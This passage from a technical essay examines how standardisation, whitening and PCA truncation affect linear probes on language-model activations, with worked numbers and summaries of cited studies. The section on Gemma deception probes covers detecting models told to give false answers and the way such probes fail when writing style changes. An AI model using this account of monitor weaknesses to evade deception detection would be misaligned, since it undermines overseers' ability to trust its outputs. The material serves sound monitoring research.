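The share also depends heavily on the layer. In Pythia-160M it rises from 5% at the embedding to 93% at layer 3, stays near that level through the middle of the model and falls to 45% at layer 10. It is 64% at the last layer, but 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model it never exceeds about 5%. Massive activations therefore take up the first component of PCA on raw activations at some layers but not at others.

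How much a very large activation on the first token harms a probe depends on pooling. A probe on the last token doesn't use the first token's activations, so in models like GPT-2 it mostly avoids the problem. A probe on the average of all tokens is affected because the average includes the first token. If a coordinate is 3,000 on the first token of every prompt and near zero elsewhere, its average is about 75 for a prompt of 40 tokens and 37.5 for one of 80. The coordinate with the most variance would then mainly reflect prompt length.

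Delisle and Tan also trained probes on averaged activations to classify the sentiment, topic or emotion of short texts. With GPT-2, average accuracy over four datasets was 80.0% both on the full activations and with the first component removed. On the first component alone it was 38.2%, not far above the roughly 35% expected from guessing. The other seven models showed the same pattern. For these tasks, the first component held most of the variance but was almost useless for classification, and keeping it did not hurt a probe that could use all the others. With 16 components, losing one to massive activations may not matter much either. Keeping only enough components to reach, say, 90% of the variance is riskier, because in GPT-2 that could be just one.

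Standardisation prevents a massive coordinate from dominating PCA, but if the data include the tokens where its massive values occur, it also suppresses the coordinate's variation on ordinary tokens. Suppose the coordinate is 3,000 on one token in 77 and varies with a standard deviation of about 1 on the others. Its overall standard deviation is then about 340, and dividing by that shrinks the standard deviation on ordinary tokens to about 0.003. If the probe is meant for ordinary tokens, dropping the massive ones before computing the means and standard deviations works better.

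### When large variance carries information

A coordinate can also have a large variance because it encodes the answer to the task. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, studied outlier dimensions, which they define as coordinates with at least five times the average variance. This property is distinct from having massive activations, though a coordinate can have both. They fine-tuned eight language models on five tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a film review is positive. They then tried to classify each sentence by comparing the value of only the highest-variance coordinate to a threshold.

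In GPT-2, this rule was right 79.7% of the time on average, compared with 81.9% for the full model. On film reviews the two were almost equal, at 91.7% and 91.8%. The rule did much worse in BERT (69.4% against 83.6%) and RoBERTa (71.2% against 88.2%). But in BERT, the coordinate with the fifth-largest variance nearly matched the full model on one task, and coordinates with more variance generally did better.

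Standardising would not harm this rule, because the threshold would move with the coordinate, but it could harm a probe that uses all the coordinates. For example, a dataset might have 400 training examples, one informative coordinate with standard deviation 10, and 500 noisy coordinates with standard deviation 0.1. On the raw data, the penalty keeps the noisy coordinates' contribution to the score close to zero. After standardisation, it restricts them no more than the informative one, and there are enough of them to fit any labels. The probe then needs a stronger penalty, or fewer components, to do as well as before. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* describes a similar trade-off for features that are either 0 or 1. Scaling these features removes the bias against rare ones but makes the estimated weights noisier.

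The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence about probes than it may appear, because fine-tuning trained the models to give exactly the answers the rule predicts. Researchers usually run probes for refusal or deception on models that nobody has trained on the probe's labels. The result is still a good reason to run a probe both with and without standardisation. People usually divide by the standard deviation to compare like with like. Sardy, in *On the practice of rescaling covariates*, objects more generally that this aim is too simplistic because it ignores more important structure in the data.

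### Other ways to rescale

Standardisation is one of several ways to preprocess the activations, which differ in how much of the shape of the activations' distribution they keep. Below, s is the root-mean-square length of the centred training activations, the rows of V are the principal components, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of their variances.

| Method | Formula | What it keeps | What it discards |
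|---|---|---|---|
| Centring only | h − μ | All distances, variances and correlations | The position of the mean |
| One overall norm | (h − μ)/s | The shape of the cloud | Its overall size |
| Standardisation | D⁻¹(h − μ) | Correlations between coordinates | Differences in their variance |
| Unit length | (h − μ)/‖h − μ‖ | Each example's direction from the mean | Its distance from the mean |
| Whitening | Λ^(−1/2)V(h − μ) | Which labellings are linearly separable | All differences in variance, and all correlations |

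Dividing every activation by the same overall norm leaves the principal components and their shares of the variance unchanged. It affects a penalised probe only by changing the effective strength of the penalty, so a researcher who tunes C over a wide enough range can ignore it.

Scaling each example to unit length is the only method in the table that can change whether two classes are linearly separable, because every other method is a linear map plus a constant. Suppose one class has points at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another has a single point at (0.5, 0.5), with coordinates measured from the mean. No line separates the classes, because the single point lies exactly between the other two. Scaling moves it to (0.71, 0.71), where a line can separate it from them. Scaling also removes differences in length, so (1, 1) and (3, 3) both move to (0.71, 0.71). This is useful when variation in length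 is a nuisance. In Pythia-1.4B, an activation's position along the first component has a correlation of over 0.999 with its length, according to Delisle and Tan. The final normalisation in a language model is similar to this method, which explains why the first component's share falls so sharply there.

Standardisation corrects for the variance of each coordinate but not for correlations between coordinates. Whitening corrects for both, giving every direction a variance of 1. If activations are whitened with the within-class covariance Σ, the difference between the class means m₁ and m₀ corresponds to the direction Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀) in the original space, which is the direction a trained probe tends towards.

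Whitening enlarges directions with hardly any variance, where the estimates are mostly noise. With 439 examples in 2,048 dimensions, most directions have no variance in the training data, and fully whitening the rest makes all training examples exactly equidistant. Delisle and Tan limit the enlargement by adding a small constant, one ten-thousandth of the largest variance, to every variance before dividing. PCA must come before whitening, because whitening gives all components equal variance and so leaves no reason to keep some rather than others.

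### Data from another source

A probe trained on standardised activations consists of its weights and the training means and standard deviations. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* therefore saves these with each probe and reuses them on other datasets. Recomputing the means and standard deviations for each dataset would change the probe's direction in the original space.

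Reusing the training means and standard deviations on data from a new source can cause errors. If all the new activations differ from the training data by the same vector, every score changes by the same amount. AUROC within the new source stays the same, but accuracy can fall sharply because the boundary is in the wrong place. Coordinates that barely varied in training can cause worse errors. If the training prompts all followed the same template, for example, a coordinate might have a training standard deviation of only 0.01. A shift of 0.5 in the new prompts is then 50 standard deviations, and if the shift varies between prompts, even a small weight on that coordinate can make it dominate the score.

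The alternative is to standardise each source separately. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does this for probes trained on activations from many different models. It first standardises each model's hidden activations with that model's own means and standard deviations, then standardises again with statistics from the training data. The first step uses all of a model's examples, including the test examples, but not their labels. That step would not be possible if the probe had to classify a single prompt from a new source.

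Separate standardisation also assumes that the classes are about equally common in every source. Suppose refusals average +1 and wrong answers −1 along the probe's direction, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the training data contain equal numbers of both. A boundary at zero misclassifies 2.3% of refusals. If 90% of the new examples are refusals, the overall mean is 0.8. Subtracting it moves the refusals' mean to 0.2, so the same boundary misclassifies 34% of them.

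### Comparing layers under one penalty

Activation vectors tend to get longer with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that, across the layers it analysed, their length grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) offers an explanation. If each of L layers adds an independent update of length 1, the residual stream has a length of about √L. A later layer must then add a larger update to have much effect, which makes the stream longer still.

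If the spread between examples in the raw activations grows with depth by the same factor of 4.4, late layers need weights 4.4 times smaller to produce the same scores, so the penalty on those weights is about 19 times smaller. A fixed C therefore regularises the late layers much less than the early ones. Accuracy could rise with depth only because the penalty was too strong for the early layers, or fall because it was too weak for the late ones.

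Standardisation removes this difference by giving every layer the same total variance. The same penalty can still suit some layers better than others, because layers differ in how their coordinates are correlated and in how far apart the classes are relative to the spread within each class. Choosing the penalty separately at each layer accounts for these differences. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) tunes the penalty on separate development data, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) chooses it by cross-validation, together with the number of components.

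A poor choice of C can sharply lower the measured accuracy at a single layer even when the activations are standardised. Jiang set C to 1/n with 64,000 training examples, which makes the penalty 64,000 times as strong as at C = 1. Accuracy at one layer fell from 0.978 to 0.418.

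## What principal component reduction keeps and discards

PCA keeps the directions in which the activations vary most and ignores the labels, so Kazei's 16 components can separate refusals from wrong answers only if those directions also distinguish the two.

### From activations to components and back

The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the training activations, each scaled to length 1. Each one's eigenvalue is the variance of the training activations along it. If the rows of V are the first k components and μ is the training mean, the reduced vector is

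x = V(h − μ)

Substituting this into the probe's score gives

s = w·V(h − μ) + b = (Vᵀw)·h + (b − (Vᵀw)·μ)

The equivalent probe on the full activation therefore has direction Vᵀw and intercept b − (Vᵀw)·μ. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* derives its conversion this way. For example, with one component (0.6, 0.8), a weight of 2, an intercept of 0.5 and a mean of (1, 1), the equivalent probe has direction (1.2, 1.6) and intercept −2.3. The activation (2, 3) scores 4.9 with both probes. If the researcher standardised the activations first, h is the standardised activation, and the last step is to divide each weight by σⱼ.

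With 16 components in 2,048 dimensions, an activation could move any distance along the other 2,032 directions without changing its score.

### Keeping every component changes nothing

Keeping all d components only rotates the points around their mean. Every weight vector w in the rotated space has a counterpart Vᵀw in the original space that gives the same scores. Rotation preserves length, so both vectors have the same L2 penalty, and probes fitted with that penalty in the two spaces make the same predictions.

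With an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, even a full rotation can change the probe. Rotating the weights (1, 1) by 45° gives (1.41, 0), which lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41 but leaves the sum of squares at 2. *Ridge Regularization* (2020), an overview of L2-penalised methods, notes that the L1 penalty also sets some weights to exactly zero. Which weights it removes depends on the choice of axes.

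The number of examples also limits the number of components. Centred training activations sum to zero, so n of them span at most n − 1 dimensions. Kazei's 439 training questions therefore give at most 438 components with nonzero variance. A penalised probe on all 438 makes the same predictions as one on all 2,048 coordinates. Any part of the weight vector outside the span of the centred training points would increase the penalty without improving the fit, so the optimal weight vector has no such part.

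PCA therefore changes an L2-penalised probe only if the researcher keeps fewer components than the training data have, or rescales them, as whitening does.

### When the signal has little variance

In a two-dimensional example with two equally common classes, the points within each class have a standard deviation of 10 on axis one and 0.2 on axis two. The class means are equal on axis one but are −0.5 and +0.5 on axis two. The total variance is 100 on axis one and 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29 on axis two, so the first principal component is axis one, with 99.7% of the variance.

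| Components kept | Accuracy on raw data | Accuracy after standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | About 81% |
| Both | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The first axis carries no information about the class, so a probe on the first component performs at chance. On the second axis, each class mean lies 2.5 standard deviations from the midpoint between them, so a threshold at that midpoint correctly classifies 99.4% of normally distributed points.

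Standardisation gives both axes a variance of 1. The axes are uncorrelated, so every direction now has the same variance and PCA cannot rank them. In a finite sample, chance produces a small correlation r between the axes. The components are then the two diagonals, with variances 1 + |r| and 1 − |r|, and the sign of r determines which one comes first. Either diagonal mixes the informative and useless axes equally, which gives about 81%.

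Suppose the class means lie a distance a on either side of the midpoint along some direction, and the standard deviation within each class is s. PCA ranks the direction by its total variance, s² + a², but how accurately a probe can separate the classes along it depends on a/s. Xu and Hsu (2019) make a similar point about regression in *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression*. Because PCA selects components by variance alone, in the worst case it keeps those that correlate least with the outcome.

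Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Principal Component Regression*, call the resulting loss "truncation bias". They measure the surviving signal with a coefficient κ, the share of the true weight vector's squared length that lies within the kept components. In the raw two-dimensional example, κ is 0 with one component and 1 with both.

### The argument for dropping components

The usual justification, as *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* puts it, is that activations lie close to a low-dimensional surface. A few components should then capture most of the variation that matters for the task, and dropping the others should reduce noise and stabilise the fit. This argument has three premises:

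1. The behaviour lies in directions of high variance.
2. The remaining directions contain only noise.
3. A probe with fewer dimensions overfits less.

Some leading components relate more to the form of an answer than to its content. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) removed components from the activations of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat while it answered multiple-choice questions about common sense. They focused on layer 12, where the activations differ sharply from those of neighbouring layers. With the top component removed, 87% of the answers kept their meaning. The removal affected stock phrasing, such as an opening "Sure! Here is the response", in 62% of answers and other wording in 21%, and left 17% unchanged.

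Removing the top three components had a larger effect. The model began to write out a rationale for each option and assess it, and removing the top ten changed little more. Liu and colleagues conclude that components two and three help turn reasoning into a conclusion, although their evidence is mainly a worked example. The same removals at other layers, such as 6 and 20, did not affect the final answers. The largest component may therefore mostly reflect format at some layers, while at others it reflects massive activations. A format component could still help a refusal probe, because refusals often open with stock phrases, but there is less reason to expect it to help a deception probe.

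Wu and colleagues tested the premise more directly, though on image networks. They trained classifiers to recognise seven kinds of object, using fewer than 500 labelled images with 20% of the labels randomly flipped, and tested them on about 9,500 other images. They fitted PCA to all the images, without using the labels.

| Image network | All features | 8 components | 8 components, then calibrated on all features |
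|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 90.2% | 86.9% | 92.9% |
| ConvNeXt-small | 90.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 92.2% | 90.3% | 95.3% |
| ConvNeXt-large | 93.2% | 92.3% | 96.3% |

Keeping eight components lowered accuracy for all four networks, although the drop for the largest was within the variation between runs. Eight components are also a tight limit for a seven-class probe, whereas a two-class probe needs only one direction.

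The last column shows a compromise between truncation and using all the features. Wu and colleagues split the labelled examples in half and use one half to fit a classifier on the leading components. They use the other half to fit a classifier on all the features, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards the first solution instead of towards zero. They then swap the halves and average the two results. This method beat the other two, so the leading components were a good starting point but the discarded ones still contained useful signal.

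*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* supports its choice of 64 principal components by reporting that the 64th explains well under 1% of the variance at every layer, and that using 64 components instead of the full activations changes AUROC by less than one percentage point.

Components that each hold very little variance can together hold a lot of it. For example, 5,000 components with 0.01% each would hold half. The AUROC comparison also covers only difference-of-means probes, which can be insensitive to what PCA removes. In the raw two-dimensional example, with 200 training points per class, the measured difference between the class means on axis one is typically wrong by about 1, which is as large as the true difference on axis two. Noise from axis one then dominates the score, and the difference-of-means probe is right only about 52% of the time. Dropping axis two barely changes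 this probe's accuracy, but it lowers a trained probe's accuracy from 99.4% to 50%.

*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found nearly identical results with 100 components and with no PCA, and concluded that PCA mainly saves computation and memory. The discarded directions may still carry signal that the kept ones duplicate, in which case removing them would not affect a trained probe.

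*H-Probes* (2026), a study of how models represent tree structures, offers some support for the premise that low-variance components are noise. When its probes used more components, removing the directions they found had a less targeted effect on the model, and the paper suggests that larger subspaces mix task structure with noise. But a low-variance direction is not necessarily noise, as Jiang's accurate parity probe shows.

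### Fewer dimensions do not always overfit less

Cover's theorem is a good reason to worry about overfitting in many dimensions, but a probe that can fit any labels does not always predict worse.

In linear regression without a penalty, test error can fall as features are added, rise to a peak where the number of features equals the number of training examples, and then fall again. Researchers call this pattern double descent. Huang, Hogg and Villar note that the error can grow without limit near the peak, and that after the peak it sometimes drops below its earlier minimum.

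When a linear probe has as many features as training examples, exactly one set of weights fits every label, including the noise, and some of those weights are usually very large. When there are more features than examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and choosing the set with the smallest norm keeps the weights moderate.

Xu and Hsu worked out the error of a regression on the k highest-variance features. Their model assumes that the components are known exactly and that all features are weakly relevant, with coefficients that are equally large on average. If the labels have no noise and k is below n, the expected error approaches

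(total variance of the discarded features) × n/(n − k)

Adding features reduces the first factor and increases the second. For 300 examples and 1,000 features, where feature j has variance 1/j, their formulas give:

| Features kept (k) | Discarded variance | n/(n − k) | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 87 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 290 | 1.2 | 30 | 37 |
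| 1,000 | 0 | Does not apply | 2.1 |

Among choices below 300 features, keeping about 87 works best, but keeping all 1,000 works better. With noisy labels, the best number to keep depends on how quickly the variances decline, and if noise dominates, the best choice is to keep almost no features.

The peak also depends on where the components come from. In ordinary principal component regression, they come from the same examples as the labels. Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024), in *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, found that this method prevents the peak for data with a few directions of high variance. This makes sense because a fit on all n − 1 components is the same as the smallest-weight fit on all d coordinates. The noise in that fit depends on how d compares with n, so it does not peak as k approaches n unless d is also close to n. Kazei's probe, with 2,048 coordinates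 and 439 training questions, is of this kind.

### Components from one dataset and labels from another

A researcher can also compute the components from a large set of unlabelled text and use the labelled examples only for the probe. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, analyse this arrangement with a model in two stages:

1. PCA on u unlabelled examples finds k components.
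2. Linear regression without a penalty predicts the labels of n other examples from their positions along those components.

The examples follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is λ. (That direction can differ between the unlabelled and labelled data.) Each label is a linear function of the example, with true weights w\*, plus noise of variance σ². Njaradi and colleagues derive exact formulas for the error when the numbers of dimensions, components and examples are all large. The squared distance between the estimated and true weights has three parts:

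- **Missing signal** is the part of w\* that the regression cannot recover. It may lie outside the kept components, or there may be too few labelled examples to determine all k weights.
- **Leaked signal** arises when a discarded direction correlates with a kept one. The regression then credits the kept direction with some of the discarded direction's effect. This part stays small in their examples.
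- **Variance** comes from the noise in the labels and from the remaining discarded signal, which looks like noise to the regression.

The variance part equals the total of those two kinds of noise times a factor that depends only on k and n:

k/(n − k) if k < n, and n/(k − n) if k > n

With 439 labelled examples, the factor is 0.04 for 16 components, 1 for about 220 and 10 for 400. It grows without limit as k approaches 439, then falls to 1 at 878 components and 0.27 at 2,048. Training error reaches zero at k = n, where the error on new examples peaks.

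Computing the components from the labelled examples removes the leak, because components are uncorrelated on the data they were computed from. It also prevents k from exceeding n.

### How much data favours how many components

When w\* points along the high-variance direction, the best number of components depends on both amounts of data:

| Unlabelled examples | Labelled examples | Best number of components | Reason |
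|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Nearly all | PCA cannot locate the important direction |
| Many | Few | Few | PCA finds the direction, which leaves few weights to estimate |
| Few or many | Many | Nearly all | The labelled examples are enough to estimate every weight |

How well PCA locates the direction depends on u, d and λ. If u is below d/(λ − 1)², the top component is unrelated to the true direction. Above that, the squared cosine between them is

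(1 − d/(u(λ − 1)²)) / (1 + d/(u(λ − 1)))

For d = 2,048 and λ = 5, this is 0.33 with 439 examples and 0.99 with 100,000. The leading components of real activations often have far more than five times the typical variance, so PCA estimates them more accurately than this, but later components are harder to estimate. Running unlabelled prompts through a model takes little compute, so a study with a few hundred labelled prompts could compute its components from many more unlabelled ones.

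How many labelled examples count as "many" depends on the noise and on how well w\* aligns with the high-variance direction. Let S be the squared length of w\* divided by σ², and r² the share of that squared length along the high-variance direction. With unlimited unlabelled data and more labelled examples than dimensions, dropping the last few components starts to help once

d/n > S(1 − r²) / (1 + S(1 − r²))

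For d = 2,048 and S = 9, truncation helps below about 2,500 labelled examples if r² is 0.5, and below about 4,300 if r² is 0.9. Noisier labels raise these thresholds. Truncation therefore helps most when labels are scarce or noisy and the behaviour lies mainly along the leading components.

Most probes have an L2 penalty, which weakens the case for truncation. Njaradi and colleagues extend their model to include a penalty of strength ρ. Without noise, the regression then recovers a share b/(b + ρ) of the weight along a principal direction with variance b. With ρ = 1, this share is 99% for a variance of 100, 50% for a variance of 1, and 1% for a variance of 0.01. Truncation instead keeps the first k directions in full and removes the rest.

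In the raw two-dimensional example, this penalty would shrink the weight on axis two to 22% of its size. Accuracy would barely change, because the weight on axis one is close to zero. Truncation to one component, however, would reduce accuracy to 50%. In the two-stage model, a strong enough penalty removes the peak at k = n and narrows the range of sample sizes where truncation is useful.

### Tests on Pythia

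Njaradi and colleagues also tested these predictions on Pythia-70M, a small open model. They trained probes on the last token's activation at the final layer, which has 512 numbers, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They varied the number of labelled sentences from 100 to 67,349. They computed the components from either those sentences or up to 102,400 passages of the model's training text, and tested 14 values of k between 2 and 512.

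With 2,000 labelled sentences and components computed from the model's training text, accuracy was highest at an intermediate k, especially for later checkpoints. With all 67,349 sentences, accuracy kept rising as k increased. Both results agree with the theory.

With only 100 sentences, the best k was high again. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to weak alignment between sentiment and the leading components. In their model, when examples are scarce, the error has one low point at small k and another far beyond k = n, where n is the number of examples. If the leading components contain little of the signal, the low point at small k is not very low, so keeping all 512 components, more than five times n, can work better.

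Chance may also have contributed, because the best k varied more between runs at this size. The reported optimum is the average of the best k over six runs. If all 14 values of k worked equally well and the best one in each run were random, the expected average would be about 105, because the largest values raise it so much. A high average at 100 sentences is therefore weaker evidence than the trends at larger sizes.

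Tuning k matched or beat using the full activations at every training size. This was almost guaranteed, because the options included all 512 components and k was chosen on the same 872 validation sentences used to report accuracy.

Njaradi and colleagues next used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M on the nine tasks of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that includes the film reviews. They replaced some of the training labels with random ones to test the effect of noise. The table gives the best k, averaged over all checkpoints and training sizes, with components computed from the labelled data. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions.

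| Task | 70M, original labels | 70M, 80% replaced | 410M, original labels | 410M, 80% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 364 | 227 | 672 | 355 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 321 | 145 | 577 | 212 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 308 | 159 | 562 | 261 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 273 | 106 | 428 | 167 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 17 | 10 | 65 | 16 |
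| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 221 | 82 | 366 | 106 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 42 | 19 | 47 | 22 |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 113 | 104 | 162 | 140 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 8 | 35 | 8 | 42 |

Fewer components generally worked better when the labels were noisier, as the theory predicts. The best number of components, averaged over the nine tasks, fell by 47% for the smaller model and 54% for the larger one. WNLI showed the opposite trend, which Njaradi and colleagues attribute mainly to its having only 634 training examples. Its validation set also often repeats training sentences with the opposite label.

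The differences between tasks are larger than the effect of noise, partly because the averages for tasks with more data, which are listed first, include larger training sizes. CoLA does not fit that pattern, since its best k is far below that of STS-B, which has less data. When two values of k tied, the smaller was chosen, so a low best k may mean only that extra components made no difference.

The theory is about linear regression, while the sentiment probes, like most probes for behaviour, minimise the logistic loss. The experiments therefore test the predicted trends but not the formulas. The peak should be in a different place, because a regression needs about n components to match n numbers exactly and reach zero training error, while a classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary. By Cover's count, about n/2 components are enough to do this for half of all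 random labellings, and fewer are enough when the labels follow a real pattern.

With about 218 principal components, a linear probe can separate half of all random labellings of 439 questions. Kazei tried between 4 and 64 components, well below that number, and the highest accuracy across layers varied by at most 5 percentage points.

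## How many components a behaviour needs, and which ones

The accuracy of Kazei's refusal probe barely depended on k. Other studies have found that one component is far too few, that ten are too few, or that the number hardly matters. These results conflict less than they seem to, because PCA orders directions by variance. The number of components a probe needs depends on how far down that order the behaviour appears, which differs between datasets as well as between behaviours.

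### Deception in four sizes of Gemma

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained deception probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, the model answers factual questions under a system prompt that tells it either to be honest or to give false answers. At every layer, Kumar trained an L2-penalised logistic probe on the activation of each response's last token and chose the penalty by cross-validation. The table gives the AUROC.

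| Components kept | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| All (no PCA) | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

One component is clearly not enough, five recover most of the signal, and ten come close to the full activation.

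The low scores in the first row, which Kumar treats as evidence against the hypothesis that deception corresponds to a single direction, are weak evidence because k = 1 tests only the direction with the most variance. The probe on the full activation also uses just one direction, its weight vector, and it separates the classes almost perfectly.

Transfer to other kinds of deception is a better test. Kumar specified in advance that a single deception direction should reach an AUROC of at least 0.90 on them, but the probes fell short. The test data were role-playing scenarios and examples from MASK, a benchmark in which the model's answers contradict its own estimated beliefs. The choice of layer does not explain the failure, because retraining the probe at the layer that worked best for the new dataset lowered AUROC slightly, by 0.048 in the 12B model and 0.028 in the 27B model.

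The probes also failed when the writing style changed. Over eight styles, including pirate talk and sarcasm, the average AUROC was 0.759 for the 4B model and 0.485 for the 27B model. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the averages on the other four to 0.979 and 0.983.

### A strong signal with no significant subspace

Kumar also used a permutation test to estimate k\*, the number of dimensions the deception signal occupies beyond what shuffled data would produce. The estimate was zero for the 4B and 27B models, even though ten components gave an AUROC above 0.99 in both. Kumar attributes this to the signal being spread over many features, which are each too weak to pass the test's threshold but which a probe can add up.

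The arithmetic works because principal components are uncorrelated over the data they come from. Let δⱼ be the difference between the two class averages on component j, and λⱼ the variance of that component. Let Q be the sum of δⱼ²/λⱼ over the components kept. If the classes are the same size, and each is normally distributed with the same covariance, the best linear probe has

AUROC = Φ(√(2Q / (4 − Q)))

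where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A component that reaches only 0.60 by itself adds 0.124 to Q. Ten of these together give 0.83, and twenty give 0.97. With 50 test examples of each class, the AUROC from guessing has a standard error of about 0.06, so a test that checked the components one at a time, and allowed for having checked twenty, would miss most of them.

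Both findings can therefore hold, but weak features explain the 1B and 12B models better than the 4B and 27B models. In the 4B model, adding the second and third components raises AUROC from 0.661 to 0.963. By the formula above, at least one of those two must reach about 0.80 alone, well above the first component. In the 27B model, the fourth or fifth must reach about 0.77. These fairly strong components occur in the two models for which k\* was zero, so the permutation test may respond to something other than how well a component separates the classes, such as its share of the variance. A k\* of zero means only that the test did not detect a subspace, and the test has little power for this purpose because it missed a signal that is easy to read.

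### When more components add little

Studies that start from a larger k usually find that the value of k makes little difference. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* uses probes on the activations of Llama-3-8B to distinguish human-written from machine-written text. The main version trains one probe per layer on 100 components and averages the scores over all layers. The table gives its AUROC on the hardest of the study's four benchmarks, with 1,500 training and 500 test texts for each task.

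| Components kept | First paragraphs | Paragraph extensions | Summaries | Style changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.907 | 0.825 | 0.932 | 0.776 |
| 50 | 0.962 | 0.927 | 0.970 | 0.874 |
| 100 | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.978 | 0.896 |
| 150 | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.907 |
| 250 | 0.974 | 0.948 | 0.976 | 0.906 |
| All (no PCA) | 0.987 | 0.952 | 0.985 | 0.910 |

Increasing the number of components from 10 to 100 raises the score by 0.046 to 0.120, and adding more yields only small gains. On the twelve tasks from the other three benchmarks, the scores for 100 components and the full activations differ by at most 0.006, but on four of those tasks both scores are 1.000, which leaves no room for a difference.

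A second version of the detector joins the components from all 32 layers into one vector. Its score drops by only 0.009 to 0.056 when k falls from 100 to 10, probably because ten components per layer still give it 320 numbers. On the hardest benchmark, both versions scored 0.007 to 0.031 higher without PCA than with 100 components on all four tasks, so PCA seems to lower scores slightly here.

Ten components were nearly enough for Kumar's probes but not for these, probably because the datasets differ. In Kumar's main dataset, the two classes follow opposite instructions, and this contrast probably accounts for much of the variance. The machine-written texts also vary in ways unrelated to who wrote them, and some of the leading components probably reflect that variation.

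Using labels can reduce the number of dimensions much further. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) divided models' written reasoning about mathematics into passages and labelled each one with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. They reduced the activations to 128 principal components and then applied linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the labels to find directions where the class averages are far apart relative to the spread within each class. With eight classes, LDA gives at most seven directions.

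For Qwen3-8B, the average AUROC over the eight operations was 0.937 with LDA and 0.938 without it, so seven directions were about as good as 128 components by this measure. For the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, LDA raised AUROC from 0.872 to 0.899. Classifiers that used only the words of each passage reached 0.849 on Qwen3-8B's reasoning and 0.802 on Gemma's.

With two classes, LDA would give a single direction. That direction can be spread over many principal components, so a behaviour does not necessarily have five or fifty dimensions just because a probe needs that many components to detect it.

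### A fixed number or a fixed share of variance

Researchers either choose the number of components, k, directly or keep enough components to reach a given share of the variance. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) set that share at 95%. They trained probes to predict whether seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, would answer trivia questions incorrectly. They needed between 97 and 184 components, depending on the model and the cross-validation fold.

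*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* fixes the number of components at 128, which explain only 52.7% of the variance at layer 22 of Gemma-2-9B. Explaining 95% of the variance at that layer would take far more components.

Part of the difference comes from the number of examples. Roy and colleagues trained on about 400 questions in each fold, which allows at most 399 components. If a model's activations varied equally in all 2,048 directions, covering 95% of the true variance would take 1,946 components, but 380 would always be enough to cover 95% of the variance in a sample of 400 examples. Collecting more examples would therefore raise k under the 95% rule, even with the same model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses about 2,000 examples and joins the activations of three tokens, so much more of the variance can fall outside the leading components.

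Keeping a fixed share of the variance makes the number of components, k, depend on the layer, because massive activations in raw data can reduce k to one at some layers but not at others. Probes at different layers then differ in how easily they can overfit as well as in the information available to them. A fixed k gives every layer's probe the same number of weights, but the share of the variance it covers changes from layer to layer.

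Neither rule measures how much of the behaviour's signal remains after reduction. The 47% of variance that 128 components leave out could contain much of that signal or none of it. For a few hundred examples, a fixed k is easier to justify, because the ratio of examples to components directly affects overfitting. With 184 components, a hyperplane can separate about 7% of all random labellings of 400 questions, so Roy and colleagues' probes at the upper end of their range depended on the penalty to limit overfitting.

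In their data, changing the threshold to 85%, 90% or 99% moved the AUROC by at most 1–2%. They chose the penalty by cross-validation, which makes the choice of k matter less. The signal was also weak, with a best AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73 depending on the model, so the AUROC had less room to fall with a poor threshold.

### The useful component can be the second or the fourth

Both rules keep only the leading components, but the jumps in Kumar's table suggest that the first component is not always the useful one. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested components one at a time on data that should favour the first. For each contrast pair, such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green", it subtracted one sentence's activation from the other's to cancel what the two have in common. The first sentence is true in some pairs and false in others, so if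 the model represents truth along one direction, the differences should point one way along it for some pairs and the opposite way for the rest. This should create a lot of variance along that direction, which PCA can find without labels.

The table gives the accuracy of single components at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. Schouten and Bloem took the activation at the answer word or at the full stop after it, and tested the first five components.

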